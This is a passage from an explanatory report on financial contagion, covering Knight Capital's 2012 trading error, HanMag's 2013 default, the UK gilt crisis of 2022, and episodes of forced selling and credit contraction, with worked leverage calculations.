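The New York Stock Exchange also relied on Knight as a designated market maker, a firm with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares. On 6 August the exchange gave Getco temporary responsibility for about 680 of Knight's securities, and it returned them a week later, according to Hedgeweek's *Knight Capital to resume NYSE and NYSE MKT designated market maker responsibilities* (2012). This is limited evidence that another firm could do Knight's work, because Getco also took responsibility for Knight's staff and systems, and much of the work may have continued as before under Getco's name.

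*Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam, 2021) uses the error as a natural experiment on trading costs. These costs usually change for many reasons at once, including news about the companies, but the error was unrelated to the companies. Stocks in which the firm built up large positions moved by about 4% and became much harder to trade, but prices and spreads (the gap between the buying and selling price) returned to normal after a day.

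Large investors' trading costs took longer to recover than spreads, staying significantly higher for more than a week. The researchers measured these costs partly by implementation shortfall, the difference between the price when an investor decides to trade and the price it gets. Pension and mutual funds are among the large investors that pay these costs, so the increase matters to savers. An assessor who looked only at spreads would have concluded too early that the market was back to normal. But a week of higher trading costs in 154 stocks is very unlikely to have changed any company's investment plans.

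A market maker is easier to replace than a bank, because a broker can redirect its orders electronically, while a borrower whose bank fails has to persuade a new lender that knows nothing about it. Replacement also depends on whether rivals are healthy. If four firms of Knight's size had stopped trading at the same time, the others would have had to handle nearly 80% more trading.

### If no investor had come forward

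Knight had at least one other offer, a $500 million loan from Citadel on 5 August, which it turned down, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by ABI. Investors competed to rescue Knight because it still had a valuable business and more assets than debts. They would have had much less reason to rescue it if the loss had wiped out its equity.

Knight's rescue money arrived on Monday 6 August, the day its trades of Wednesday 1 August came due, because US share trades then settled three business days after the deal. If Knight had defaulted after selling its unwanted shares, the clearing house that guaranteed its trades would have had to cover any cash Knight could not pay. If the positions had still been open, the clearing house would have had to trade billions of dollars of the same 154 stocks, probably pushing prices against itself.

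Clearing houses cover a member's default from several sources. A common order is:

1. the collateral that the failed member posted against its trades;
2. the failed member's own contribution to a shared default fund;
3. some of the clearing house's own money;
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund;
5. extra payments that the clearing house can demand from the surviving members.

Innocent firms start to lose money at the fourth step. The table below compares Knight's resources at the end of June with its roughly $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The last column shows how long each resource would have lasted if Knight had kept losing money at the same average rate of about $10 million a minute.

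| | Amount | Share of the unwanted positions | Time until used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net capital of Knight's main US brokers | $292 million | 4.4% | 29 minutes |
| Cash held by the whole group | $365 million | 5.5% | 36 minutes |
| Actual loss | $460 million | 6.9% | 45 minutes |
| Equity without intangible assets | $1,064 million | 16% | 104 minutes |
| All equity | $1,497 million | 22.5% | 146 minutes |

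On these figures, Knight's creditors would have been at risk if the error had continued until about 11:15 a.m. The real limit was probably earlier, because a firm that closes in a hurry rarely gets full value for its assets. The pace of losses might also have changed as the positions grew.

After its actual loss of $460 million, Knight could have closed with about $600 million more in assets than debts, before the costs of closing. About 1,400 employees would have lost their jobs, too few to show up in national employment figures. Small brokers would have had a difficult few days. Knight owed customers $432 million, mostly in a futures business it had bought in June. Brokers must keep such money separate from their own, so customers would probably have got it back, though perhaps after a delay.

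Knight had one direct link to household borrowing through a subsidiary that made reverse mortgages, which let older homeowners borrow against their homes. The subsidiary had promised these customers up to $302 million more. If Knight had closed, someone else would have had to make those payments. A federal agency insured the loans, which would have made it easier to find a replacement lender. An assessor looking only at the trading business would have missed this link.

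### The SEC's market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 so that brokers would not "jeopardize their own financial condition" or "that of other market participants". The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block mistaken or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

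Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit. In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, objects that Knight made its worst mistakes in 2003 and 2005, before the rule existed. Varma also argues that a program that receives orders only from other programs would not normally repeat their checks. This reasonably explains how the error began, but a capital limit works whatever the cause. If Knight had blocked new orders once the unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have lost about $7 million at the same 6.9% rate. A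 smaller position would also have moved prices less.

Cancelling trades is another way to shrink a loss. In August 2013 a faulty system at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders, according to the SEC (2015). JD Supra reports that the bank faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. This took the gains back from the traders on the other side. Such a decision could determine whether a small broker survives.

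### When the loss exceeds the firm's equity

On 12 December 2013, an employee setting up an options-trading program at HanMag entered zero where a formula should have divided by 365, according to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). The program made 39,000 losing trades in 143 seconds. HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, about $41 million, but had only 20 billion won in equity, according to NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*. The loss was 2.3 times its equity. Knight lost about eleven times as much in dollars, but this was less than a third of its equity.

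Bizhankook reports that the Korea Exchange refused HanMag's request to delay settlement. The exchange owned the clearing house, which paid HanMag's trading partners from the default fund. According to Vaghela's *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* (2014), every member of the exchange's derivatives market lost part of its contribution to the fund, while the exchange paid nothing. The clearing house had skipped the third step in the list above. It then asked the surviving members to refill the fund.

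Yoon (2015) reported that some brokers returned their gains, but one foreign fund had made more than 90% of the profits and kept them. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* reports that HanMag sued the fund, the American firm Casia Capital, for 10 billion won and lost in South Korea's Supreme Court after nine years. The exchange won a separate claim for 41.1 billion won against HanMag's bankruptcy trustee. This amount is close to the whole loss, which suggests that little of HanMag's equity was available as cash when the trades came due.

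The order of payment also affects how strict a clearing house is about which firms may join and how much collateral they must post. It has less reason to be strict if other members' money is used before its own. After HanMag's default, the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, planned to review the order in which losses are covered at every clearing house in the world, according to *Korea trading error prompts global clearing house review*. The Korea Exchange gained the power to correct or reject orders priced too far from the last trade.

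HanMag's failure still did not spread to households. The clearing house's members included large international banks, and a bill of about $41 million shared among them was too small to affect their lending. An assessor therefore has to check whether each firm that must pay next can bear the loss. Those firms may be less able to bear it if they hold the same investments as the one that failed, because the clearing house will then demand cash just as their own losses are growing.

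## Does the loss force other investors to sell?

A loss can reach investors who never dealt with the failed firm if they own the same assets and bought them with borrowed money. When gilt prices fell in September 2022, funds serving British pension schemes needed to sell several times a normal day's trading in gilts all at once. Fixed rules also led investors to sell large amounts of shares in August 2007 and November 2026, but with no visible harm to borrowers. How far the damage spreads depends mainly on how much investors have to sell compared with what buyers can absorb, and on whether lenders base their rates on the falling price.

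### What a leverage target requires

The rule for how much a leveraged investor must sell after a fall in prices comes from the equity it has left. With assets A and leverage L, it starts with equity of A ÷ L. If prices fall by a fraction r, its equity drops to A ÷ L − rA, which supports assets of only A − LrA at the old leverage. The investor still holds A − rA, so it has to sell the difference:

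sales needed = (A − rA) − (A − LrA) = (L − 1) × r × A

The funds in the gilt crisis had leverage of about 4, according to *Monetary policy consequences of financial stability interventions* (Bandera and Stevens, 2024). A fund with that leverage might hold £4 of gilts, with £3 of debt and £1 of equity. If gilts fall 20%, its gilts are worth £3.20 and it still owes £3, so its equity falls to £0.20 and its leverage rises to 16. To get back to 4, it must sell £2.40 of gilts, three-quarters of what it has left.

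A fund needs much less new money from its own investors than it would otherwise have to raise by selling assets. Each £1 of new money supports £L of assets, so at leverage of 4 the fund needs £0.60 to avoid selling £2.40. Bandera and Stevens found the same four-to-one ratio when they simulated possible rescues. Lending to pension schemes, on condition that they passed the money to the funds, steadied the simulated market as much as gilt purchases four times as large.

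Most funds do not correct every small rise in leverage. Bandera and Stevens describe a fund, used by Volkswagen's pension scheme, that aimed for leverage of about 2.5 to 3.5. If leverage passed about 7.5, the fund had one business day to bring it back down. The table shows how much room a limit of 7.5 leaves.

| Starting leverage | Sales needed per £100 of assets after a 10% fall | Fall that takes leverage to 7.5 | Fall that wipes out the equity |
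|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £10 | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | £20 | 23% | 33% |
| 4 | £30 | 13% | 25% |

A limit like this delays the selling but makes it more sudden, because funds that start with similar leverage and hold similar bonds will all reach the limit at about the same time.

### When sales cause more sales

Now let A stand for the assets of all the investors who follow the same rule, and suppose that each pound they sell lowers the price by a fraction k. Their first sales, (L − 1)rA, push the price down by a further (L − 1)kA × r. It is convenient to write g for (L − 1)kA, the feedback factor. The second fall is then g × r, which leads to more sales and a third fall of g² × r, and so on. If g is below 1, the total settles near:

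r + gr + g²r + … = r ÷ (1 − g)

An initial fall of 5% becomes 10% if g is 0.5, and 20% if g is 0.75. If g is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the last, so the fall keeps growing.

Small changes in the number of buyers can determine whether the market is stable. Suppose that funds with leverage of 4 hold £100 billion of gilts, and each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.2%. Then g is 3 × 0.002 × 100, or 0.6, and a 5% fall grows to 12.5%. If nervous buyers withdraw, so that each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.35%, g rises to 1.05 and the market becomes unstable, even though the funds have not changed.

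This reasoning comes from Brunnermeier and Pedersen, who called the process a loss spiral. They also described a margin spiral, in which lenders demand more security as prices become volatile, which lowers L. After a 10% fall in gilt prices, the fund in the example has £3.60 of gilts and £0.60 of equity, and must sell £1.20 of gilts to return to leverage of 4. If its lender will now accept leverage of only 3, it must sell £1.80.

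Bandera and Stevens derived the same feedback factor for the gilt market but warn against reading it too literally. A fund cannot lose more than its equity, and very low prices eventually attract buyers. A value above 1 therefore means the fall continues until something outside the formula stops it.

### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income for life, usually rising with inflation. The scheme uses long-term interest rates to calculate what those promises cost in today's money, and the cost rises when rates fall. Gilts also gain value when rates fall, so owning enough of them offsets the increase. But many British schemes couldn't afford enough gilts, and wanted to own shares as well. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let them do both, by using repo and derivatives to get exposure to more gilts than the schemes'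 money could buy.

Wilkins (2024) reports in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy* that British pension schemes had about £1.4 trillion in LDI strategies by the end of 2021. These strategies covered about 80% of the country's defined-benefit market, compared with 40% in the United States and 35% in the European Union. Dutch schemes also used LDI, but with less leverage and a wider mix of bonds. They faced a smaller rise in yields in autumn 2022, and their sales did not disturb the wider market.

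Higher yields helped most of these schemes overall, because the cost of their promises fell by more than the value of their assets. But the schemes would see that benefit over decades, and the LDI funds had to find cash within days.

About 85% of the money in liability-driven investment was in accounts that each served a single pension scheme, and managers could often use the scheme's other assets to raise cash. The rest was in pooled funds. Chen and Kemp (2023) report that some 1,800 schemes invested in about 175 pooled funds, in an International Monetary Fund paper titled *Lessons from the United Kingdom's Liability-Driven Investment (LDI) Crisis*. Trustees of these schemes often needed one to two weeks to approve a sale of other assets and send the money, but in September 2022 the funds needed it by the next business day.

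### Five trading days in September 2022

A week after the Bank of England stepped in, its deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022), gave Parliament a day-by-day account of the crisis. The table combines his account with details from Chen and Kemp and from *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023).

| Day | Change in long-term gilt yields (percentage points) | Events |
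|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | Up 0.2 | The Bank raises its interest rate to 2.25% and confirms plans to sell gilts |
| Friday 23 September | Up 0.3 | The government announces £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts, and LDI managers first report concerns |
| Monday 26 September | Up 0.5 | The pound hits a record low, and LDI managers warn of very large sales |
| Tuesday 27 September | Down 0.2 in the morning, then up 0.67 by evening | LDI managers say that several funds will soon owe more than they own |
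| Wednesday 28 September | Down more than 1 | The Bank announces late in the morning that it will buy gilts |

The price of a long-term bond is very sensitive to its yield, so even these seemingly small changes caused large losses. Wilkins reports that 30-year gilts lost 24% of their value by 28 September, and 30-year index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, lost 38%. A fund with leverage of 4 that held only ordinary 30-year gilts would have kept £0.04 of each £1 of equity. If it held only the index-linked gilts, its debts would have exceeded its assets by £0.52 for each £1 of equity it started with.

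On Monday, the managers' warnings implied at least £50 billion of extra sales within a short time, compared with normal trading in long-term gilts of about £12 billion a day. Some funds had already tried to sell and found no buyers. By Tuesday evening, managers expected several funds to start closing down the next morning. The banks that had lent to them would then have taken the gilts and probably sold them too.

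LDI funds typically held enough spare collateral to cope with a rise in yields of about 1 percentage point. On past evidence this looked cautious, because the largest daily rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. In 2018 the Bank tested how pension schemes and other investors would cope with a sudden 1-point rise and found a cash shortfall of only £1.4 billion. But it left out pooled funds and assumed that everyone could move money in time. Wilkins estimates that demands for cash and collateral totalled £66 billion between 23 and 28 September 2022.

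Regulators later told pension schemes to use only LDI funds that could withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. In Bandera and Stevens's model, cash equal to 2.75% of the funds' assets would have halved the extra fall in gilt prices that their selling caused.

### What the Bank bought

The Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day for 13 working days, or as much as £65 billion in all. It accepted offers only at relatively low prices, so that investors would sell to it only as a last resort. In the first six days it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion investors offered.

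Yields started to rise again on 30 September, and the gap between buying and selling yields for 30-year gilts reached five times its pre-crisis level. On 10 October the Bank doubled its daily limit on purchases to £10 billion, and the next day it started buying index-linked gilts as well. It stopped buying on 14 October, as planned, having bought £19.3 billion of gilts. It sold them all between 29 November and 12 January without disrupting the market.

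Pension schemes and LDI funds sold about £37 billion of gilts over the whole period, and investors other than the Bank bought almost half of them. The schemes also put an estimated £33 billion into the funds, which they raised partly by selling shares and company bonds. Each pound of new equity lets a fund keep more than a pound of gilts, so this money probably did more to reduce the selling eventually than the Bank's purchases did. However, it could not have arrived by 28 September.

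### How much of the fall came from forced selling

Investors sold gilts that week because they expected higher interest rates and distrusted the government's budget, and some also had margin calls to meet. Wilkins, who sat on the Bank's financial stability committee, finds no sign that the Bank's rate decision caused the later rise in yields. The market had expected the decision, and the 0.2-point rise in yields that day was similar to moves abroad. Investors did come to expect further rate rises after 23 September, but largely because of the tax cuts.

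It is harder to separate the budget's effect on yields from that of the forced selling. On 28 September, 30-year yields fell by more than a percentage point within hours, although the government had not changed its plans. This suggests that much of the earlier rise came from the shortage of buyers. The fall probably overstates that effect, because some traders mistook the Bank's purchases for a new round of quantitative easing, which is large-scale bond buying to lower interest rates.

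The fall in index-linked gilts also suggests forced selling. LDI funds dominated that market, and index-linked gilts fell much further than ordinary gilts of the same length. Bandera and Stevens say that expected inflation was, if anything, rising, so a drop in expected inflation would not explain the gap.

Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker estimate that the funds' selling caused half of the fall in gilt prices, which implies a feedback factor of about 0.5. In Bandera and Stevens's model, index-linked gilts fall 27.6% with LDI funds and 14.7% without them, which implies a factor of 0.47. This is only weak confirmation, because they adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual 27.6% fall, and they took the 14.7% from ordinary gilts, which LDI funds were also selling.

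The IMF paper gives no percentage. Chen and Kemp say that forced selling contributed to the jump in yields, but also point out that yields came down for good only after the government dropped most of its tax cuts, on 14 and 17 October. By then the Bank had been buying gilts for more than two weeks. If forced selling had been the only cause, yields should not have risen again in early October.

Even a reliable estimate of 0.5 would describe only the average over the crisis. According to Wilkins, the funds completed less than £5 billion of sales before 28 September. Prices fell so far on so little trading probably because dealers knew much larger sales were coming and cut their bids in advance. Estimating k from a normal day's trading would have made the market look far safer than it was.

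### What happened to mortgages

Wilkins reports that lenders withdrew about 40% of British mortgage deals after the budget because they could no longer work out what to charge. The two-year swap rate, which lenders use to price two-year fixed mortgages, reached 6%. According to the data firm Moneyfacts, the average two-year fixed mortgage rate was 4.74% on the day of the budget and 6.65% on 20 October. That increase adds about £230 a month to the repayments on a £200,000 loan over 25 years.

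Few people paid the peak rate, because borrowers usually agree a mortgage weeks or months before they draw the money, and many waited for rates to fall. The average rate on newly drawn mortgages rose from 2.84% in September to 3.67% in December, according to the Bank's statistics. Mortgage approvals for house purchases fell by more than a third over the same months, so some of the harm fell on people who postponed or gave up on moving.

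Advertised two-year mortgage rates fell to about 5.3% by spring 2023. In July they rose above their 2022 peak, without a gilt crisis, because the Bank of England was raising its interest rate to fight inflation. The 2022 crisis therefore brought forward, by some months, rates that many borrowers would have faced anyway.

Forced selling caused about half of the fall in gilt prices, but probably a smaller share of the rise in mortgage rates. LDI funds were selling gilts with 20 or more years to run, while a two-year swap rate mainly reflects what investors expect the Bank's rate to be over the next two years. In late September, investors expected the Bank to raise its rate quickly to offset the tax cuts. The disorder in the gilt market made it harder for lenders to judge what to charge, which may explain the sudden withdrawal of mortgage deals better than it explains the level of rates afterwards.

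The gilt crisis was not fully contained, because credit to households got measurably worse. It also had smaller effects elsewhere. For example, some property funds stopped investors from withdrawing their money. But the damage caused by the funds that sold gilts, rather than by the budget, was modest and lasted for months at most.

### Would it have been much worse without the Bank?

Cunliffe's letter explains why the Bank feared a sudden tightening of credit. Many pooled funds would have defaulted, and prices would have dropped again as their banks sold the gilts. Other institutions would then have had to sell assets to raise cash. Cunliffe wrote only that this "may have led to" tighter credit, a more cautious claim than Breeden's.

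The evidence from before the rescue supports the first part of this account. Buyers had gone, sales were leading to more sales, and the pooled funds could not get cash elsewhere in time. It is less certain that a broken gilt market would have caused a serious loss of credit.

Little lasting damage followed. British output was roughly flat in the last quarter of 2022, and unemployment stayed below 4%. Bandera and Stevens's model also shows only a weak effect on companies and the wider economy, because the trouble is concentrated in index-linked gilts, which few other investors trade. But the model assumes that every LDI fund survives. The Bank was worried about what would happen if some failed, so the model's results are not evidence that the Bank's fears were exaggerated.

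There are better reasons to doubt the worst case. The pension schemes were in good financial health and wanted to buy gilts again as soon as they could raise the money. Bandera and Stevens stress in *Stable gilts and stable prices* that sales by LDI funds would not have affected prices if other institutions had been able to buy. Those institutions could not do so within three days, but at such low prices they might have within a few weeks. Without the Bank's intervention, the most likely result was a much deeper fall in gilt prices and several weeks in which lenders could hardly price a mortgage. A recession was possible, but the evidence does not show that one was likely.

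### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost large sums at the same time. These funds bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short those they rated as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. Many used similar models and therefore held similar shares.

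Andrew Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to reconstruct the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which bought the previous day's losing shares and sold the winners. The strategy lost about 6.9% from 7 to 9 August and regained 5.9% on 10 August. A fund whose purchases and short sales were each four times its equity would have lost about 27% by the end of 9 August. If it then cut its positions to meet a leverage limit, it would have missed much of the next day's recovery.

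Khandani and Lo hypothesized that one large fund or bank trading desk had sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to meet margin calls on other investments. The sale would have pushed prices against everyone with the same positions and forced some of them to sell too. This hypothesis fits the quick recovery well, since prices should return once forced sellers have finished.

The S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August, while these funds were losing money. The funds were selling some shares and buying back others, which changed the relative prices of shares but had little effect on the overall market level. Lenders don't set the terms of mortgages or business loans by the difference between two groups of shares. Goldman Sachs and a few outside investors also put $3 billion of new equity into one of Goldman's funds on 13 August, within days of the losses. Pooled LDI funds had no way to raise equity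 that quickly.

A severe recession began in December 2007, but the quantitative funds did not cause it. If Khandani and Lo are right about the first seller, losses may have spread from the mortgage and credit markets to the funds.

### Leveraged funds on 5 November 2026

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises its investors a multiple, m, of an index's or a share's return each day. To do this, a fund worth V keeps exposure of m × V. If the market moves by r, its exposure becomes mV(1 + r), while its value becomes V(1 + mr). It now needs exposure of mV(1 + mr), so by the end of the day it has to trade:

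mV(1 + mr) − mV(1 + r) = m(m − 1) × r × V

For example, a fund worth $1 billion that promises three times the market's daily return must sell $240 million after the market falls 4%. This is the forced-selling formula with L equal to m and A equal to mV. The formula also holds for funds that promise the opposite of the market's return. For these funds, m is −1 and m(m − 1) is 2, so they also sell when the market falls, which adds to the other funds' selling.

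US shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, when investors were already worried about AI companies. Morgan Stanley estimated that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares that day, the most since its data began in 2007, according to 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), a Chinese report on the bank's analysis. Hedge funds that bet on some shares and against others cut their net leverage by 5%, their fifth-largest daily cut since 2010.

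Small investors sold a net $151 million of individual shares that day, according to Vanda Research figures reported in International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). They were on course for their heaviest selling since March 2020 until they bought more than $100 million in the last ten minutes. The leveraged funds' estimated sales were more than 300 times small investors' net sales, and they followed from a formula that anyone could have worked out in advance.

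The $57 billion is close to the £50 billion of sales that LDI managers warned of in 2022, but it was a fraction of one day's trading in US shares, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The LDI sales would have equalled more than four days' trading in their market. Leveraged funds also adjust every day, so their losses have less time to build up. A fund with a multiple of three would lose everything only if its index fell by a third in one day, and US exchanges stop trading for the day if the S&P 500 falls 20%. Funds that track a single company's shares do not have the same protection.

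Leveraged funds do most of their trading near the close, so when the market falls sharply, their sales can push down the closing prices that lenders use for other investors' margin calls.

Prices did not recover soon afterwards, and shares fell again in the week to 20 November. But investors put a net $33.9 billion into US exchange-traded funds of all kinds that week, according to Randall (2026), in *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week*. They moved towards safer holdings but did not leave the market. The Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. By early December there was no sign that forced selling had reduced lending, though a month is too short for a change in lending to show up clearly in the figures.

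### French government bonds in autumn 2026

Forced selling of government bonds is more worrying than forced selling of shares because so many other borrowing costs depend on government bond yields. In October 2026, the yield on French 10-year government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2002 (Euronews, *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002*, 2026). The extra yield investors demanded over German bonds reached 1.67 percentage points, up from 0.92 at the European Central Bank's September meeting (EconoTimes, *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision*, 2026).

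The main causes were political. Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) cites continuing street protests and doubts about whether France could repair its public finances. Market participants told the Bank of England that hedge funds had added to the rise in yields by cutting their leverage. The Bank didn't estimate how much they added, so nobody can yet divide the rise by cause as Pinter and his colleagues did for gilts.

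The bond sales tightened borrowing conditions across the eurozone, according to Euronews' *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?* (2026). In this respect, the French episode was more serious than the fall in shares two weeks later. But if hedge funds caused only a small part of the rise in yields, the budget dispute caused most of the harm, and that harm would have happened without any forced selling.

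Hedge funds use similar strategies in several countries' bond markets, so losses in France could have led them to sell British gilts as well. The Bank found little evidence of this, and gilts continued to trade normally. It warned that the result could be different in a severe crisis, when hedge funds forced to sell quickly might also pass losses to the banks that lend to them.

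## Do lenders cut credit to firms and households?

A bank that takes losses may lend less, which can harm people who have never owned a share or a bond. In the United States, for example, house prices began to fall in 2006, and losses on home mortgages weakened lenders, which then cut credit. The country lost about 8.7 million jobs in the recession that followed. Economists largely agree that the cut in credit caused some of those job losses, but they disagree about whether it did more damage than household debt.

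### How mortgage losses became a recession

The trouble started in conduits and structured investment vehicles, separate companies that banks had set up to hold mortgage securities and other loans. They raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a short-term debt secured on a pool of loans, which they had to replace every few days or months. In early August 2007, asset-backed paper made up more than half of the $2.2 trillion of American commercial paper, according to *Leveraged Losses* (Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues, 2008).

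On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Many buyers of asset-backed commercial paper then refused to renew it because they could not tell which pools contained the bad loans. Home mortgages made up only about a quarter of the loans behind the paper.

Many of the vehicles began to draw on their emergency credit lines with banks. This expanded the balance sheets of banks that wanted to shrink them, which Greenlaw and colleagues call "lending against their will". Where they still had a choice, the banks lent less to one another, and by January 2008 they had tightened their conditions for good-quality mortgages and business loans.

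Investment banks relied more on repo. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick tracked repo haircuts, the gap between what a bond is worth and what a lender will advance against it. For mortgage securities and other privately issued debt, the average haircut rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Investment banks had only $4 or $5 of equity for each $100 of assets, so they could not meet even a 10% haircut without selling assets.

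Gorton and Metrick called this a run on repo, because lenders were withdrawing money from dealers much as depositors withdraw it from a bank. Later work by Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov suggests the collapse of asset-backed commercial paper removed more funding than the run on repo did. Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, takes a middle position in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), describing a run by almost every kind of short-term lender to financial firms.

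The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. A money market fund that held Lehman's commercial paper could not repay its investors in full, and investors rushed to leave similar funds. They also turned away from securities backed by credit card debt and car loans, although those loans never defaulted on the scale of the worst mortgages. The shortage of money then affected borrowers who had nothing to do with housing.

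Victoria Ivashina and David Scharfstein found that new loans to large companies fell 47% in the last quarter of 2008 from the previous quarter, to 79% below their peak in the spring of 2007. Banks that relied more on deposits and less on short-term market funding cut their lending less. Total business loans on banks' books still rose that autumn because frightened companies drew on credit lines that banks had promised them years before, so an assessor who watched only the total would have missed the fall in new lending.

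Many firms borrow to pay wages and suppliers before their customers pay them, so a firm that loses its credit may have to cut jobs quickly. It can also postpone buying machinery. Households lost credit too. Bernanke cites a study by Benmelech, Meisenzahl and Ramcharan, which found that American car sales fell most in counties where buyers had depended on finance companies instead of banks. Many of those companies had raised their money through asset-backed commercial paper.

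Even a firm with a long-term loan could lose it. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on the firm's debt relative to its profits. If a firm breaches one, the lender may demand early repayment or reduce the credit line. Chodorow-Reich and Falato found that weaker lenders were more likely to reduce credit after a breach, and that this explains most of the difference in credit supply between borrowers in 2008 and 2009.

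### From $400 billion of losses to a fall in output

In February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed, Greenlaw and colleagues estimated how much the mortgage losses would reduce lending and output. One of their methods used earlier housing busts in California, Massachusetts and Texas, where house prices fell by 10 to 15% and foreclosures roughly tripled. A national bust of that kind would put an extra $1.5 trillion of mortgages into foreclosure. If 55 to 60% of those mortgages ended in repossession and lenders lost half of each loan, total losses would be about $400 billion.

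The next steps use the same leverage arithmetic as for the gilt funds. A lender with leverage of 10 that loses $1 must shed another $9 of assets to return to that ratio. The calculation covers American banks, securities dealers, hedge funds and government-sponsored mortgage companies, which together held $20.5 trillion of assets.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that falls on leveraged American lenders | About half of $400 billion | $200 billion |
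| Loss left after they raise new equity | Half of $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Remaining equity | $2.05 trillion − $0.10 trillion | $1.95 trillion |
| Assets they can hold if leverage falls from 10 to 9.5 | $1.95 trillion × 9.5 | $18.5 trillion |
| Fall in their total assets | $20.5 trillion − $18.5 trillion | $1.98 trillion |
| Fall in credit to borrowers outside the group | 46% of $1.98 trillion | $910 billion |
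| Effect on the growth of total borrowing | | 3 percentage points lower |
| Effect on economic growth over the next year | 3 × 0.44 | 1.3 percentage points lower |

The 46% is the sum of the lenders' own equity, which is 10% of their assets, and outsiders' deposits, which are 36%. These are the only sources from which the lenders can fund credit to outsiders. The figure excludes lending between lenders to avoid double counting, because if one bank holds another's bonds and both shrink by reducing that debt, no household or firm loses a loan.

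Greenlaw and colleagues had to guess how much equity the lenders would raise and how far they would cut their leverage. If the lenders replaced the whole loss and kept their leverage at 10, lending would not fall. If they replaced the whole loss but reduced leverage to 9.5, their assets would shrink by about $1 trillion. A small cut in leverage therefore has about the same effect as losing $100 billion of equity. If they raised no equity and cut leverage to 9, credit to outsiders would fall by $1.77 trillion.

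The evidence is weakest for the link from credit to output. Firms also borrow less when they expect poor sales, so a fall in lending may result from a recession rather than cause it. To isolate changes that began with lenders, Greenlaw and colleagues used stress in the market for loans between banks and a survey of banks' willingness to make consumer loans. They called their result "very rough", and its margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice their estimate.

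Hatzius (2008) updated the estimate in September 2008, assuming losses of $500 billion, and put the cut in growth at 1.5 percentage points. American output fell by about 4% from its peak. The calculation left out the fall in housebuilding and in homeowners' wealth, so this doesn't refute it. But it also assumed an orderly adjustment, whereas house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter, about twice as far as in the three regional busts.

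### Why a loss inside a bank does more damage

Losses of $400 billion were less than 2% of the value of American shares at the time. Mishkin (2008), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in *On "Leveraged Losses"* that share prices sometimes fall by that much in a day with hardly any effect on the economy.

Whether lenders cut credit after asset prices fall depends on who owns the asset. Leveraged institutions held less than 1.3% of American shares but about half of home mortgage debt. A $400 billion fall in shares would therefore have cost them about $5 billion, while the same loss on mortgages would have cost them $200 billion. Most shareholders have no debt secured on their shares, so they can wait out a fall without selling.

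The effects on output also differ. At Econbrowser's rate of 2.7 cents per dollar lost, households that lost $400 billion on shares would spend about $11 billion less. Greenlaw and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 percentage points amounts to about $190 billion of lost output. Both figures are uncertain, but no plausible error in either would make them equal.

A borrower that has to replace its bank usually pays more. Bernanke explains this with the external finance premium, the difference between the total cost of borrowing and the return on a safe asset such as a government bond. Part of the premium covers the cost of checking the borrower and monitoring the loan, and a new lender has to start that work from scratch.

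A bank that takes a loss can keep lending if it has equity to spare or can quickly raise more. The banks that lost money when Archegos failed in 2021 did not visibly cut their lending. Credit Suisse bore more than half of the loss and raised nearly $2 billion from investors the following month. Whether an automated trading error leads a bank to cut lending depends largely on how the loss compares with the equity the bank holds above the regulatory minimum. A bank with little equity above that minimum may start refusing loans long before its equity runs out.

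### Firms with weaker and healthier lenders

A recession reduces both lending and employment, so a fall in both does not show that credit cuts caused job losses. *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (Chodorow-Reich, 2014) therefore compared firms that faced the same recession but had different lenders. It matched about 2,000 companies outside finance with their pre-crisis lenders, some of which came through Lehman's failure in much better health than others. If credit did not matter, the health of those lenders should not have affected employment at the firms.

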